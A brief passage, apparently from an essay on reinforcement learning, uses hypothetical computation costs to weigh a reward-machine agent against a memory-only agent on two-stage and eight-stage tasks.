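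Suppose the agent with the reward machine needs 1 unit of computation for a two-stage task and 4 for an eight-stage task. If the agent with only memory needs 2 and 8, a designer could reasonably skip the machine and use the extra computation. If it needs 2 and 2,000,000, computation won't become cheap enough to make up the difference for a long time.
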